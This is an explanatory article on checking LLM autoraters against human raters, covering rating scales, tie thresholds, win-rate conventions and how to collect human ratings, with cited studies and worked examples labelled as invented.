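# Checking Autoraters Against Human Judgement: Seven-Point Scales, Tie Thresholds and Win Rates

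## What an autorater's scores, ties and win rates are

An autorater is a language model that grades the outputs of AI systems in place of human raters. It is also called an LLM (large language model) judge or an autograder. For example, a team might switch its customer service chatbot to a cheaper underlying model and want to know whether the answers are still as good. There is no answer key, because two good replies to the same question can differ in almost every sentence. So the team takes 200 real questions, or prompts, and collects an answer to each from the old system and the new one. An autorater then reads each pair and judges which answer is better, and by how much. The team later writes in its release notes that the new system is "of comparable quality".

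The 200 judgements aren't enough to establish this on their own, though it may well be true. Somebody also had to decide what counts as a tie, how to handle ties, and how large a shortfall still counts as comparable. The conclusion also assumes that people would have judged the same pairs roughly as the autorater did.

Most teams would still rather have the test than not. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes what usually happens without one: users complain that a product feels worse after a change, and the team is "flying blind". For *LLM Comparator*, Kahng, Wexler and colleagues (2024) talked to more than 20 people at Google who work on language models. By early 2024, developers there commonly used an autorater to compare a new model with the deployed one on a few hundred to a few thousand prompts before paying for human evaluation.

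Autoraters were rare before 2023. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Language models acted as judges in under 1% of the papers from before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025, by which time they were more common than human evaluation. Researchers use autoraters mostly to save time and money. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test built from professional work tasks, a single expert comparison took over an hour on average. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate, from a pilot with three graders on each of two tasks, that its best autorater cost less than a thousandth as much as nonexpert graders for similar accuracy. *Foundational Autoraters* (2024) adds that human ratings are subjective and vary from rater to rater.

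An autorater's scores are useful only if they track what people would have said, and many researchers don't check whether they do. Yang and colleagues found that 16% of the 2025 papers checked a model judge against humans, which is roughly a third of the papers that used one. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) found a lower rate in research on how well models estimate their own uncertainty, where 14 of the 61 papers with an automated judge validated it. A check can also mislead if it doesn't report who the humans were. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had one model score 1,600 news summaries that two groups of people had already rated. Its scores correlated at 0.55 with those of three experts and at 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they show no such pattern. The crowdworkers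 agreed with one another quite well, so they were not answering at random.

### Absolute and side-by-side ratings

An autorater can grade in two ways. In an absolute rating, it scores one output on its own, for example from 1 to 7. In a side-by-side rating, it compares two outputs to the same prompt. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) calls absolute ratings "point-wise", and both terms are common.

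Absolute ratings are more widely useful than pairwise comparisons. Dev and colleagues point out that often there is no second response to compare with, or the evaluator needs to know how good an answer is, not just which of two is better. A team with absolute ratings for both systems can still compare them by subtracting one score from the other, but this doesn't mean the two methods are equivalent.

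An autorater can give two responses the same score and still pick a winner when it compares them directly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5 scored responses one at a time from 0 to 100. It used about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and 67% of the pairs tied. When the same model compared the two responses directly in 7,000 pairs, with "tie" as a permitted answer, it almost always picked a winner. Many of the ties therefore came from coarse scoring, since the model could distinguish the responses when it saw them together. Only human ratings of the same pairs can show whether people would agree with its picks.

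### Two hundred comparisons

Suppose the chatbot team chose side-by-side ratings on a seven-point scale. Each pair gets a score from -3 (the old system, or baseline, is much better) through 0 (about the same) to +3 (the new system is much better). The counts below are invented.

| Signed score | Judgement | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| -3 | baseline much better | 24 |
| -2 | baseline better | 26 |
| -1 | baseline slightly better | 20 |
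| 0 | about the same | 30 |
| +1 | new system slightly better | 70 |
| +2 | new system better | 20 |
| +3 | new system much better | 10 |

The mean is the sum of each score multiplied by its count, divided by 200. The negative scores contribute -144 and the positive ones +140, so the total is -4 and the mean is -0.02, which is effectively zero on a scale from -3 to +3.

The new system wins more often than it loses, but its losses tend to be larger. 70 of its wins are by a single step, while 50 of its losses are by two or three. The mean is zero, as it could also be for two systems whose answers nobody can tell apart. A regular user would mostly notice slightly better answers, and occasionally a much worse one. That may be a fair trade for a recipe assistant, but it probably isn't for one that explains how to take a medicine, and the team can't tell from an average which situation it is in.

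Another problem with the mean is that it assumes the steps on the seven-point scale are equal in size. The scale is ordinal, so it only puts the steps in order. A score of +2 ("better") indicates a clearer preference than +1 ("slightly better"), and +3 ("much better") a clearer one than +2, but nothing in the wording makes the two gaps equal.

Changing the numbers assigned to the labels can change which system is ahead on the 200 pairs, even if every judgement stays the same. When "slightly better", "better" and "much better" count for 1, 2 and 3, the mean is -0.02. If they count for 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so that each further step adds less, the mean is +0.08 and the new system is ahead. If they count for 1, 2 and 4, which gives "much better" more weight, the mean is -0.09 and the baseline is ahead. Both alternatives keep the labels in the same order, and the autorater's answers give no reason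 to prefer either of them to 1, 2 and 3.

Rudd and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test over the more familiar t-test for comparing two systems' absolute ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. The t-test compares means, whereas the Wilcoxon test ranks the differences between scores, which makes it less dependent on the exact spacing of the scale points. It still depends on that spacing to some extent, because it subtracts one score from the other before ranking the differences.

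A win rate avoids most of this. It counts each pair as a win, a tie or a loss, based only on which side of a line the score falls, and reports how often the new system comes out ahead. A win by one step therefore counts the same as a win by three. Rudd and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of autoraters, noting that plain win-or-lose ratings can hide nuanced differences. The loss of detail is serious in the invented data, because the most striking feature there is the size of the wins and losses.

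### From judgement to claim

Getting from the 200 pairs to the sentence in the release notes involves five stages: output pair, signed score, verdict, win rate and conclusion. Somebody makes a choice at each stage, and a reader who sees only the conclusion can't reconstruct the earlier stages. Two documented cases show how much these choices can vary. The first is the Google practice that Kahng and colleagues describe. The second comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, for which human annotators compared responses on a seven-point scale. The steps after the rating are the same as with an autorater.

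Whoever builds the pairs chooses the baseline and the prompts. The Google teams used either the deployed model or another model with a good record as the baseline. Meta collected about 7,000 prompts, made about 60% of them hard and only 10% easy, and kept them from the teams that built the models so that nobody could tune a model to the test. The mix of difficulty affects the result. Two competent systems will both handle an easy question, so an easy set would probably produce many scores of zero and make almost any change look harmless.

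The signed score depends on the rater, the wording of its instructions, the scale, and how many times it grades each pair. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity under different designs. Changing the scale alone shifted the average gap between model and human ratings by up to 0.93 points on a 1–7 scale, but the typical design came within about 0.1 points of the human average. In the Google setup, the autorater answered in words, and software turned "A is much better" into 1.5, "A is better" into 1.0, and so on down to -1.5. Because a model may answer differently on a second try, the teams often repeated the rating and averaged the results.

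The verdict then depends on a tie threshold, the largest score difference that still counts as a tie. Google counted anything above 0.3 as a win, anything below -0.3 as a loss, and the rest as ties. Suppose that "slightly better" is worth 0.5, as the spacing of the other values suggests, and that the autorater grades a pair six times. Four answers of "slightly better" and two of "about the same" average 0.33, which is a win. Three of each average 0.25, which is a tie. Meta set a much higher threshold, counting only "better" and "much better" as wins. On the 200 invented pairs, Meta's rule would remove 70 of the new system's wins but only 20 of the baseline's.

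The tie rate, the share of comparisons that end in ties, also varies with the rater. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) examined nearly 14,000 comparisons between arguments and found that people had called 14% to 18% of them ties, depending on which quality they were judging. Mistral-7B, a small and now old model, gave up to 92% ties when told to reason step by step, while larger models gave fewer. A high tie rate alone therefore doesn't show whether two systems are equally good or the rater can't see the difference.

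To turn verdicts into a win rate, the team has to decide how to count ties. Meta left them out of its charts. Patwardhan and colleagues added them to the wins in one of their headline figures, reporting that experts judged 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models they tested in 2025, to be at least as good as a human professional's. Microsoft's *Grader*, the manual page for a tool that compares a new version of a system with its baseline, lists the default passing mark as 0.5, or "tie or better". A fourth option is to count each tie as half a win, which puts parity at 50%. The choice hardly matters when there are few ties, but when there are many, the same verdicts can produce very different percentages.

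Last, a developer has to choose what to claim. Kahng and colleagues mention a model with a win rate of 56%, which a developer could report as "better", "slightly better" or "about as good" without misquoting the figure. The Llama 3 report describes the largest Llama 3 model as roughly on par with GPT-4 because the win rates lay within the margin of error for nearly all capabilities. This reasoning is common, but a team that runs fewer comparisons has a wider margin of error, and so is more likely to find two systems "on par". To support a claim of "comparable quality", a team has to decide beforehand how large a difference it would ignore, and then run enough comparisons to rule out a larger one.

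## Choosing the rating scale

Before anyone rates a pair, the chatbot team has to define the rating scale. They need to specify whether ratings are absolute or side-by-side, because both kinds can use a seven-point scale.

### Two seven-point scales

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to read a summary, list its flaws and rate its quality on an absolute scale from 1 to 7, with 7 for a perfect answer. The chatbot team's scale from -3 to +3 instead measures the difference in quality between two answers.

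The table gives sample wording for both scales. The side-by-side labels follow *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a collection of human preferences from the chipmaker NVIDIA, except for the middle label, which NVIDIA left out. The explanations after the colons and the absolute labels below 7 are invented. Answer A is the baseline. The rater sees the answers labelled only by letter, and if the team swaps the two answers, it flips the sign of the rating afterwards.

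| Absolute | How good is this answer? | Side-by-side | Which answer is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Useless or harmful | -3 | A is much better: B fails the user and A doesn't |
| 2 | Very poor: only fragments are usable | -2 | A is better: most users would notice |
| 3 | Poor: the user would have to ask again | -1 | A is slightly better: it takes a close reading to see why |
| 4 | Acceptable: answers the question, with clear gaps | 0 | About the same: no difference that would matter to the user |
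| 5 | Good: some minor faults | +1 | B is slightly better: it takes a close reading to see why |
| 6 | Very good: nothing a user would complain about | +2 | B is better: most users would notice |
| 7 | Perfect: no room for improvement | +3 | B is much better: A fails the user and B doesn't |

Absolute and side-by-side ratings are easiest to confuse when a team stores both as 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "about the same" on the side-by-side scale. A mean of 4.0 then indicates parity with the baseline on that scale but mediocre quality on the absolute scale. Subtracting one absolute score from another doesn't give a side-by-side rating. The difference can take thirteen values, from -6 to +6, rather than seven, and a gap of 2 doesn't necessarily correspond to "better".

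Absolute scores also depend on how closely the rater looks for flaws. In the OpenAI experiment, people working alone gave model-written summaries an average of 5.6 and found fault with 54% of them. People who also saw model-written criticisms gave an average of 4.9 and found fault with 78%. A stricter rater comparing two answers would presumably mark both down, so much of the drop in scores should cancel in a side-by-side rating.

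### With or without a midpoint

A midpoint lets the rater report that neither answer is meaningfully better. NVIDIA removed it to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and to make people look harder at small differences. Three to five people rated most pairs, and NVIDIA averaged the three most similar ratings and rounded the result, which still produced ties. For example, two ratings of -1 and one of +1 average -0.33, which rounds to 0. NVIDIA dropped the 22% of pairs that ended up at 0. That is reasonable for training a model on clear preferences, but a team checking whether two systems are comparable would be discarding some of its most relevant evidence.

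With a single autorater, there is no disagreement between raters to reveal a near-tie, so a forced choice records every near-tie as a win for one side. In the invented data, a forced choice would affect the 30 pairs rated "about the same". If those pairs split evenly between the two systems, the comparison hardly changes. But if the autorater tends to pick the answer it reads first, and the new system's answer always comes first, all 30 could become wins for the new system. A team that forces a choice should have the autorater grade each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties.

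NVIDIA did keep an option, "Neither response is valid", for pairs so bad that picking a winner is pointless. This option is useful even on a scale with a midpoint, because a score of 0 doesn't distinguish two excellent answers from two useless ones.

### Why seven?

The evidence here suggests that the choice of rating scale is mostly a matter of convention. Meta used seven points for Llama 3. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a review of how researchers evaluate medical uses of these models, found that five-point scales were the most common in that field. Researchers also used three, four and six points, and sometimes 10 or 12 in public health.

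*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the range of a scale matters. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six existing tests, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The study compared the average human score with the average model score using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set runs higher than the other or orders the items differently.

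| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Open-ended answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

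The 0–5 scale did best overall and on four of the six tests. It also had the smallest average gap between human and model scores, at 11.1% of the scale's range, compared with 12.2% for the 0–10 scale and 11.5% for the 0–100 scale.

These differences are small compared with those between tasks and between models. Agreement on open-ended answers, which most resemble a chatbot's, was at most 0.57 on every scale. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o's agreement with the human average was 0.816 and Mistral-7B's was 0.596, so a team would gain far more from choosing a better autorater than from changing the rating range.

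The dip at 0–10 is also odd, because 0–100 should have come last if shorter scales were simply better. Much of the dip seems to come from the six men on the human panel, who agreed with one another at 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, compared with 0.904 on 0–5 and 0.898 on 0–100. Agreement among the six women stayed between 0.920 and 0.933 throughout. In a group of six, one or two people who used the scale unusually could produce a drop like that.

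The experiment doesn't show whether a seven-point scale is better, because it didn't include one. It also allowed fractional scores throughout, such as 3.25 on the 0–5 scale, so it compared the scales' ranges rather than their numbers of steps. It didn't cover side-by-side ratings.

Li and colleagues give a good reason not to mix scales. They measured each model's agreement with itself across three rating ranges, and the average was 0.958 on moral choices but only 0.740 on open-ended answers. A model that gives an answer 4 out of 5 won't reliably give it 80 out of 100, so a team that changes its scale between releases can't simply convert the old scores.

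### Coarse scores and the within-prompt problem

A longer scale doesn't guarantee finer scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Eddie Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values on a 0–100 scale and gave tied scores to 66.5% of the pairs, compared with 16.1% in the reference labels that came with the data. Rounding its scores to a fixed 20-step scale left the tie rate almost unchanged, so the longer scale did little to separate the answers.

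GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. To see how these figures can differ, suppose people and an autorater both use the absolute seven-point scale to rate the chatbot's answers to two questions, one easy and one hard.

| Question | System | People | Autorater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | Old | 6 | 7 |
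| Opening hours | New | 7 | 6 |
| Disputed refund | Old | 2 | 3 |
| Disputed refund | New | 3 | 2 |

The correlation over the four answers is 0.88, even though people score the new system higher on both questions and the autorater scores the old one higher on both. The correlation is high only because people and the autorater both give higher scores to answers to the easy question than to answers to the hard one. Subtracting each question's average from its two scores removes that effect. On each question, people's scores become -0.5 for the old system and +0.5 for the new one, the autorater's become +0.5 and -0.5, and the correlation is -1.

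Real data are less extreme, but most of the variation Landesberg measured was still between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. Using GPT-5's scores to choose one of four answers found the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. This achieved 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. Adding deliberately unhelpful answers to the test raised the overall correlation to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the good answers apart.

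A team comparing two systems on the same prompts should look at the within-prompt figure, because subtracting one score from the other removes whatever the prompt contributed to both. An autorater's random mistakes largely cancel when scores are averaged over many prompts, and Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be the right check for ranking whole systems. But adding prompts doesn't cancel mistakes that consistently favour one system, as in the refund example.

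GPT-5 was more accurate and gave fewer ties when it compared two answers directly than when it scored them separately. On the 7,000 pairs it judged both ways, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and tie-aware agreement with the reference labels, which counts a tie as half right, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. GPT-5's separate scores tied on 3,662 pairs where the reference labels favoured one answer. When it compared those answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of the pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%, well above chance.

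Five hundred of the 7,000 pairs set an ordinary answer against a deliberately unhelpful one, which inflates the totals. In a stricter test, the judge had to find the best of four answers, and Landesberg counted the tokens (the units of text a model processes) each method used. There, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. The reference labels are also a proxy for quality rather than new human ratings.

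People can also give two answers the same score and still prefer one of them. NVIDIA's annotators rated each answer for helpfulness on a five-point scale before comparing the two. When both answers had the same score, the annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

### Finer verdicts can be worse

The evidence suggests that direct comparison works less well when the grader uses a more detailed scale. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had several models compare the answers of 18 systems. In one version the grader named a winner, and in the other it chose from five verdicts, ranging from much worse through equal to much better. They then compared each resulting ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena's human votes, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order.

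The five-point version mostly ranked the systems less accurately. On the AlpacaEval prompts, it cut GPT-4o's correlation from 0.88 to 0.66, and that of Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, from 0.90 to 0.50. On the harder Arena-Hard prompts, GPT-4o fell only from 0.94 to 0.92, and GPT-4 Turbo rose from 0.94 to 0.95. Gao and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle with the more complicated instructions. Gao and colleagues also had to convert the five-point verdicts into wins and losses before ranking the systems, which may have added errors.

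*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) also found that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, matched the human preference on fewer individual pairs when it had more options to choose from. On MT-Bench, it matched 80.0% of pairs with two options, 78.1% with three and 77.1% with five. On RewardBench, the figures were 74.2%, 73.2% and 70.0%.

All of these graders are old by late 2026, and neither paper tried a seven-point comparison. The losses were smallest for the strongest graders, so a current model may well handle seven labels without trouble, but more labels won't necessarily give a team more information.

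### Averaging over the model's probabilities

Some of the lost detail is recoverable without changing the scale. Just before a model writes its score, it has assigned a probability to each possible score. Software normally keeps the likeliest one and discards the rest. The alternative is to multiply each score by its probability and add up the results:

expected score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 7 × p(7)

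Suppose the autorater gives one answer a 5% chance of scoring 4, a 55% chance of 5 and a 40% chance of 6. It gives a second answer a 40% chance of 4, a 55% chance of 5 and a 5% chance of 6. The answers tie if we compare their most likely scores, which are both 5, but the first has a higher expected score (5.35 against 4.65).

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two methods in 120 combinations of model, task and prompt, and averaging was more accurate in 92. When the models gave absolute ratings on RewardBench without first writing an explanation, averaging raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. For direct comparisons, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 89.7% to 90.5%, but Llama's from 58.9% to 68.6%.

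For absolute ratings, most of the improvement from averaging the possible scores, instead of taking the most likely one, came from breaking ties. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied for 17% of pairs, and averaging picked the right answer in 72% of those. Lengthening the scale from 9 to 99 points reduced Llama's tie rate from 35% to 24% but raised GPT-4o's to 20%.

When GPT-4o explained its reasoning before giving a score, the spread of its probabilities shrank by more than half, because the explanation had mostly settled the score. This left less information for averaging to recover. With averaged scores, skipping the explanation gave better results in 30 of 40 cases, although the difference was slight for GPT-4o and much larger for the smaller models. These results come from brief explanations by 2024 models, so they are weak evidence about current models that reason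 at length.

When an autorater compares a pair side by side in both orders, averaging the two sets of probabilities before picking a verdict works better than picking two verdicts and combining them. With three options, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. When the two orders produce opposite verdicts, the probabilities still show which verdict the model gave the higher probability.

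Some providers don't show customers the probabilities. A team can approximate the same number by repeating the rating several times and averaging, as the Google teams did, but this costs more. With either method, the scores are no longer whole numbers and exact ties almost disappear, so the team has to decide how small a difference to treat as a tie.

### Rubric items or one overall rating

A team can also replace the overall rating with a rubric, a list of specific criteria that the rater scores one by one. A question like "Does the answer give the correct refund deadline?" depends less on the rater's taste than "How good is this answer?" It is less clear whether the total rubric score measures quality better than a single overall rating.

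In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), experienced lawyers using rubrics did little better than chance at ranking answers by quality. For 30 legal tasks, the researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality. The 51 lawyers either scored the answers against an expert-written rubric or chose the better of two. Their choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and their rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a choice and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

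The gap looks much wider in the paper's other main figures, rank correlations of 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for rubrics. These come from pooling all the judgements on each task before ranking the three levels. Pooling averages out individual errors, so judgements that only modestly favour the right order can still produce a perfect ranking. The win rates better indicate how far a team can trust a single judgement.

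About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, which helps explain why the rubric totals separated the levels so poorly. Eight autoraters also did better with choices than with rubrics. But the better answers tended to be longer, and the researchers estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. The rubric also differed from the choice in two ways, being itemised rather than overall and absolute rather than side-by-side, so the study can't show whether a single 1–7 rating would have beaten the rubric.

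A Google study of health advice supports using yes-or-no items rather than rating scales. In *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*, Metwally and McDuff (2025) and their team broke broad rating questions into many narrow yes-or-no ones and used a model to select those relevant to each answer. Raters agreed with one another more on these items than on ordinary rating scales, and took about half as long. The team then had a model answer health questions for 141 people with conditions such as diabetes, with and without their key test results. An autorater using yes-or-no items consistently gave lower scores to the answers that lacked the results. With rating scales, the drop was smaller and less reliable. Metwally and McDuff add that the nuance of a rating scale can still be useful in some situations.

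Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared itemised and overall ratings of student essays and of how well models follow instructions. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which reflects how closely two raters' rankings match. On instruction following, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.536 for an overall 1–5 rating. With yes-or-no items, it was 0.464 when GPT-4o answered each item separately and only 0.167 when it answered them all at once, because it then tended to say yes to everything. Huynh and colleagues suspect that itemised ratings did worse partly because the total gives trivial and vital requirements the same weight. On essays, splitting the rating helped on the task with the most complicated overall instructions and mostly didn't on the other two, although asking the questions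 separately usually beat asking them in a single batch there too.

The health and legal results are compatible if itemised rubrics work best when someone can write down in advance what a good answer contains. A missing test result is easy to put on a list, but two lawyers may recognise the strength of a legal argument without being able to say which criterion it falls under.

### Which scale for which purpose

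A side-by-side scale with a midpoint is the natural choice for deciding whether a new system can replace an old one. It catches differences that separate scores would miss, and raters can still answer "about the same". Seven labels make sense if the team will use the extra steps, for example to investigate severe losses like the 24 pairs at -3 in the invented data. If the team only wants to know which system wins more often, three labels are enough and may be more reliable with a weaker autorater.

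A team that isn't sure which scale to use can collect seven labels and merge them into three later, which keeps both options open. The merged verdicts may differ from those a three-point scale would have produced, because the extra options may change how the rater judges. The team could have the autorater grade 50 or so human-rated pairs on both scales to see if one is clearly worse. With so few pairs, a small difference in agreement wouldn't mean much.

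An absolute scale suits a team that is tracking one system over time or enforcing a minimum standard. If it can, the team should average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the autorater assigns to each. It should also keep the autorater, the wording and the range of the scale fixed, because otherwise the scores may change even when the system hasn't.

Yes-or-no items are best for firm requirements and for finding out why an answer failed. The chatbot team might ask whether each answer quotes the right price and whether it invents a refund policy. It should report each result separately, because in a combined score several passes on tone and formatting could outweigh an invented policy.

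## Collecting human ratings to check the autorater against

The chatbot team needs people to rate the same 200 pairs as the autorater to find out whether they agree with its scores. The way the team chooses the pairs, and the standard it later judges the autorater by, can make a mediocre autorater look as good as a person.

### Which pairs to rate

The pairs should come from the comparisons the autorater will face, here real customer questions answered by both systems, because easier pairs inflate agreement. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, an automated judge picked the same winner as people in 72.4% of the cases where people had a preference. Agreement was only 46.7%, no better than chance, when the judge's own scores for the two outputs were less than 2 points apart, and 58.2% when they were 2 to 5 points apart. *Deep Research,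 Shallow Evaluation* (2026) similarly found that agreement between people and models on long research answers fell when the comparison included only the best systems and rose when it included only the most dissimilar ones.

Two versions of one chatbot will probably produce many pairs of responses that are close in quality. People vote "tie" more often when models are closely matched. In data from Chatbot Arena, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models and 21.1% across closely matched pairs. In the invented data, the autorater scored 120 of the 200 pairs between -1 and +1, so a random sample would contain many close pairs.

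If close pairs are rare, the team can sample extra ones and adjust the overall agreement rate afterwards. Suppose people agree with the autorater on 90% of clear pairs and 60% of close ones. With 80 clear pairs and 120 close ones, overall agreement is 72%. A sample with equal numbers of each would give 75%, and a sample of only clear pairs would give 90%. Weighting the two rates by their real shares, 40% clear and 60% close, gives 72% again.

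*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, balanced its human-rated sample across high and low scores, although most real outputs scored near the top. It calls the balanced sample the more stringent test. This may be true for exact agreement, but correlation usually rises when a sample contains more bad outputs, as it did when Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers.

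With only 200 pairs, the team can avoid the problem by having people rate all of them.

### What the raters see

Human raters should get the same question, labels and definitions as the autorater. Otherwise, a disagreement may only show that they answered different questions. *ActReview* (2026), which evaluates models that write peer reviews, gave its human annotators the same side-by-side task as its model judge, hid which system had written each output and randomised the order. A rater who knows that one answer comes from the cheaper system may look harder for its faults. Randomising the order spreads any preference for the first answer evenly across the two systems.

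Presentation affects absolute ratings too. In *SAM Audio* (Shi, Tjandra and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project on separating sounds in a recording, people scored two outputs side by side, and an output got lower scores when the other one was better. If people see both answers while the autorater scores each one alone, part of any difference between the human and autorater scores will come from the presentation.

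Studies differ on whether to ask raters for details before or after their verdict. *Command A* (2025), the report on a language model from the company Cohere, had annotators score each answer and note common faults before stating a preference. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, had raters submit an overall verdict, which the software locked before showing them the detailed questions. The second order stops raters from changing their verdict to fit the details. Either order is defensible, but the autorater should follow the same one as the human raters.

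The team also needs a way to catch careless raters. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts compare Chinese paintings. The software made them look at each pair for at least ten seconds, and each expert saw 30 pairs twice. The experts gave the same verdict both times on 78.3% to 93.3% of these repeated pairs. Zhao and colleagues also reviewed the experts who deviated most from the group, but kept all of them. Keeping them seems right unless there is evidence of carelessness, because removing people for disagreeing raises the measured agreement without improving anyone's judgement.

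### How many people per pair

If the team has time for 600 human judgements, about 20 hours at two minutes each, it could have three people rate all 200 pairs or ten people rate 60 of them. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, describe this as a trade-off between breadth and depth, based on the research paper *Forest vs Tree*. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the usual three to five raters per item are too few, and a reliable test needs at least ten. The best split depends on the measure, though. Majority votes need many items and fewer raters, while measuring the full spread of opinion takes more raters.

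Other work puts the requirement even higher. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) found that even five to ten ratings per item were not enough for many common measures. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for each rater's habits across items raised the ideal number of raters from 40 to 100 on one data set.

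These studies are about how many ratings a reliable significance test needs, which is probably a harder problem than estimating how often an autorater agrees with a typical person. For the chatbot team, four to six people who all rate the same pairs would be a reasonable minimum. If the same people rate throughout, the team can see each person's rating habits, and some of the checks described below need at least four raters, or in some cases six.

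The team should keep every individual rating, labelled with the rater who gave it. *ActReview* averaged its two annotators' verdicts when they disagreed, instead of making them settle on a winner. If the file contains only agreed verdicts, the team can't tell how much the raters disagreed, which it needs to know to interpret the autorater's results.

### The human ceiling

An autorater's agreement with people is hard to interpret without the human ceiling, which is how well one person agrees with other people on the same items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had labelled texts. Agreement between people averaged 0.61 on the seven tasks where they agreed more and 0.28 on the other seven, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. All the models but the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 on the first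 group and between 0.29 and 0.44 on the second. A score of 0.44 would therefore be below the human average on the first group but above it on the second.

The ceiling also changes with the systems being compared, even on the same task. In 2023, Meta compared its Llama 2 chat models with rivals on about 4,000 prompts, using the chatbot team's seven labels, and had three people rate each pair. Their agreement, measured with Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was towards the bottom of that range when the two models won about equally often, as with the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT, and towards the top when one was clearly better. A team that took its ceiling from a lopsided comparison and applied it to two similar systems would expect too much of the autorater, while one that took its ceiling from similar systems and applied it to a lopsided comparison would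 let a weak autorater pass.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for undesirable behaviour towards users, used agreement between people as the ceiling for its model judge. In each of three pairs, both people labelled the same 30 responses, and the judge labelled all 90. The judge agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Both figures compare one rater with another on the same responses.

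*ReFigBench* makes a less convincing comparison. It reports that its judge agrees with people more often (72.4%) than people agree with each other (59.1%). But the human figure comes from only 154 pairs that more than one person rated, while the judge's comes from 2,990 ratings. The judge's figure also leaves out every case where a person called a tie. When ties count as a possible answer, the judge agrees with people only 51% to 53% of the time, so if the 59.1% includes ties, people agree with each other more often than the judge agrees with them.

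### Pooled labels flatter the autorater

Researchers often combine several people's ratings into one pooled label, such as the median or the majority vote, and then measure how well the autorater matches it. They compare the result with how well individual people match one another. This comparison favours the autorater, because a pooled label is less noisy than one person's rating.

Suppose one answer in every pair is truly better, and each person independently picks it 80% of the time. Two people agree 68% of the time, because both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. The majority vote of three people is right 89.6% of the time. If a fourth person with the same accuracy stands in for the autorater, that person agrees with the majority 74% of the time and appears to beat the 68% ceiling set by agreement between two people.

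The team tests human raters the same way it tests the autorater. It holds out each rater in turn and compares that rater's answers with the pooled label of the others.

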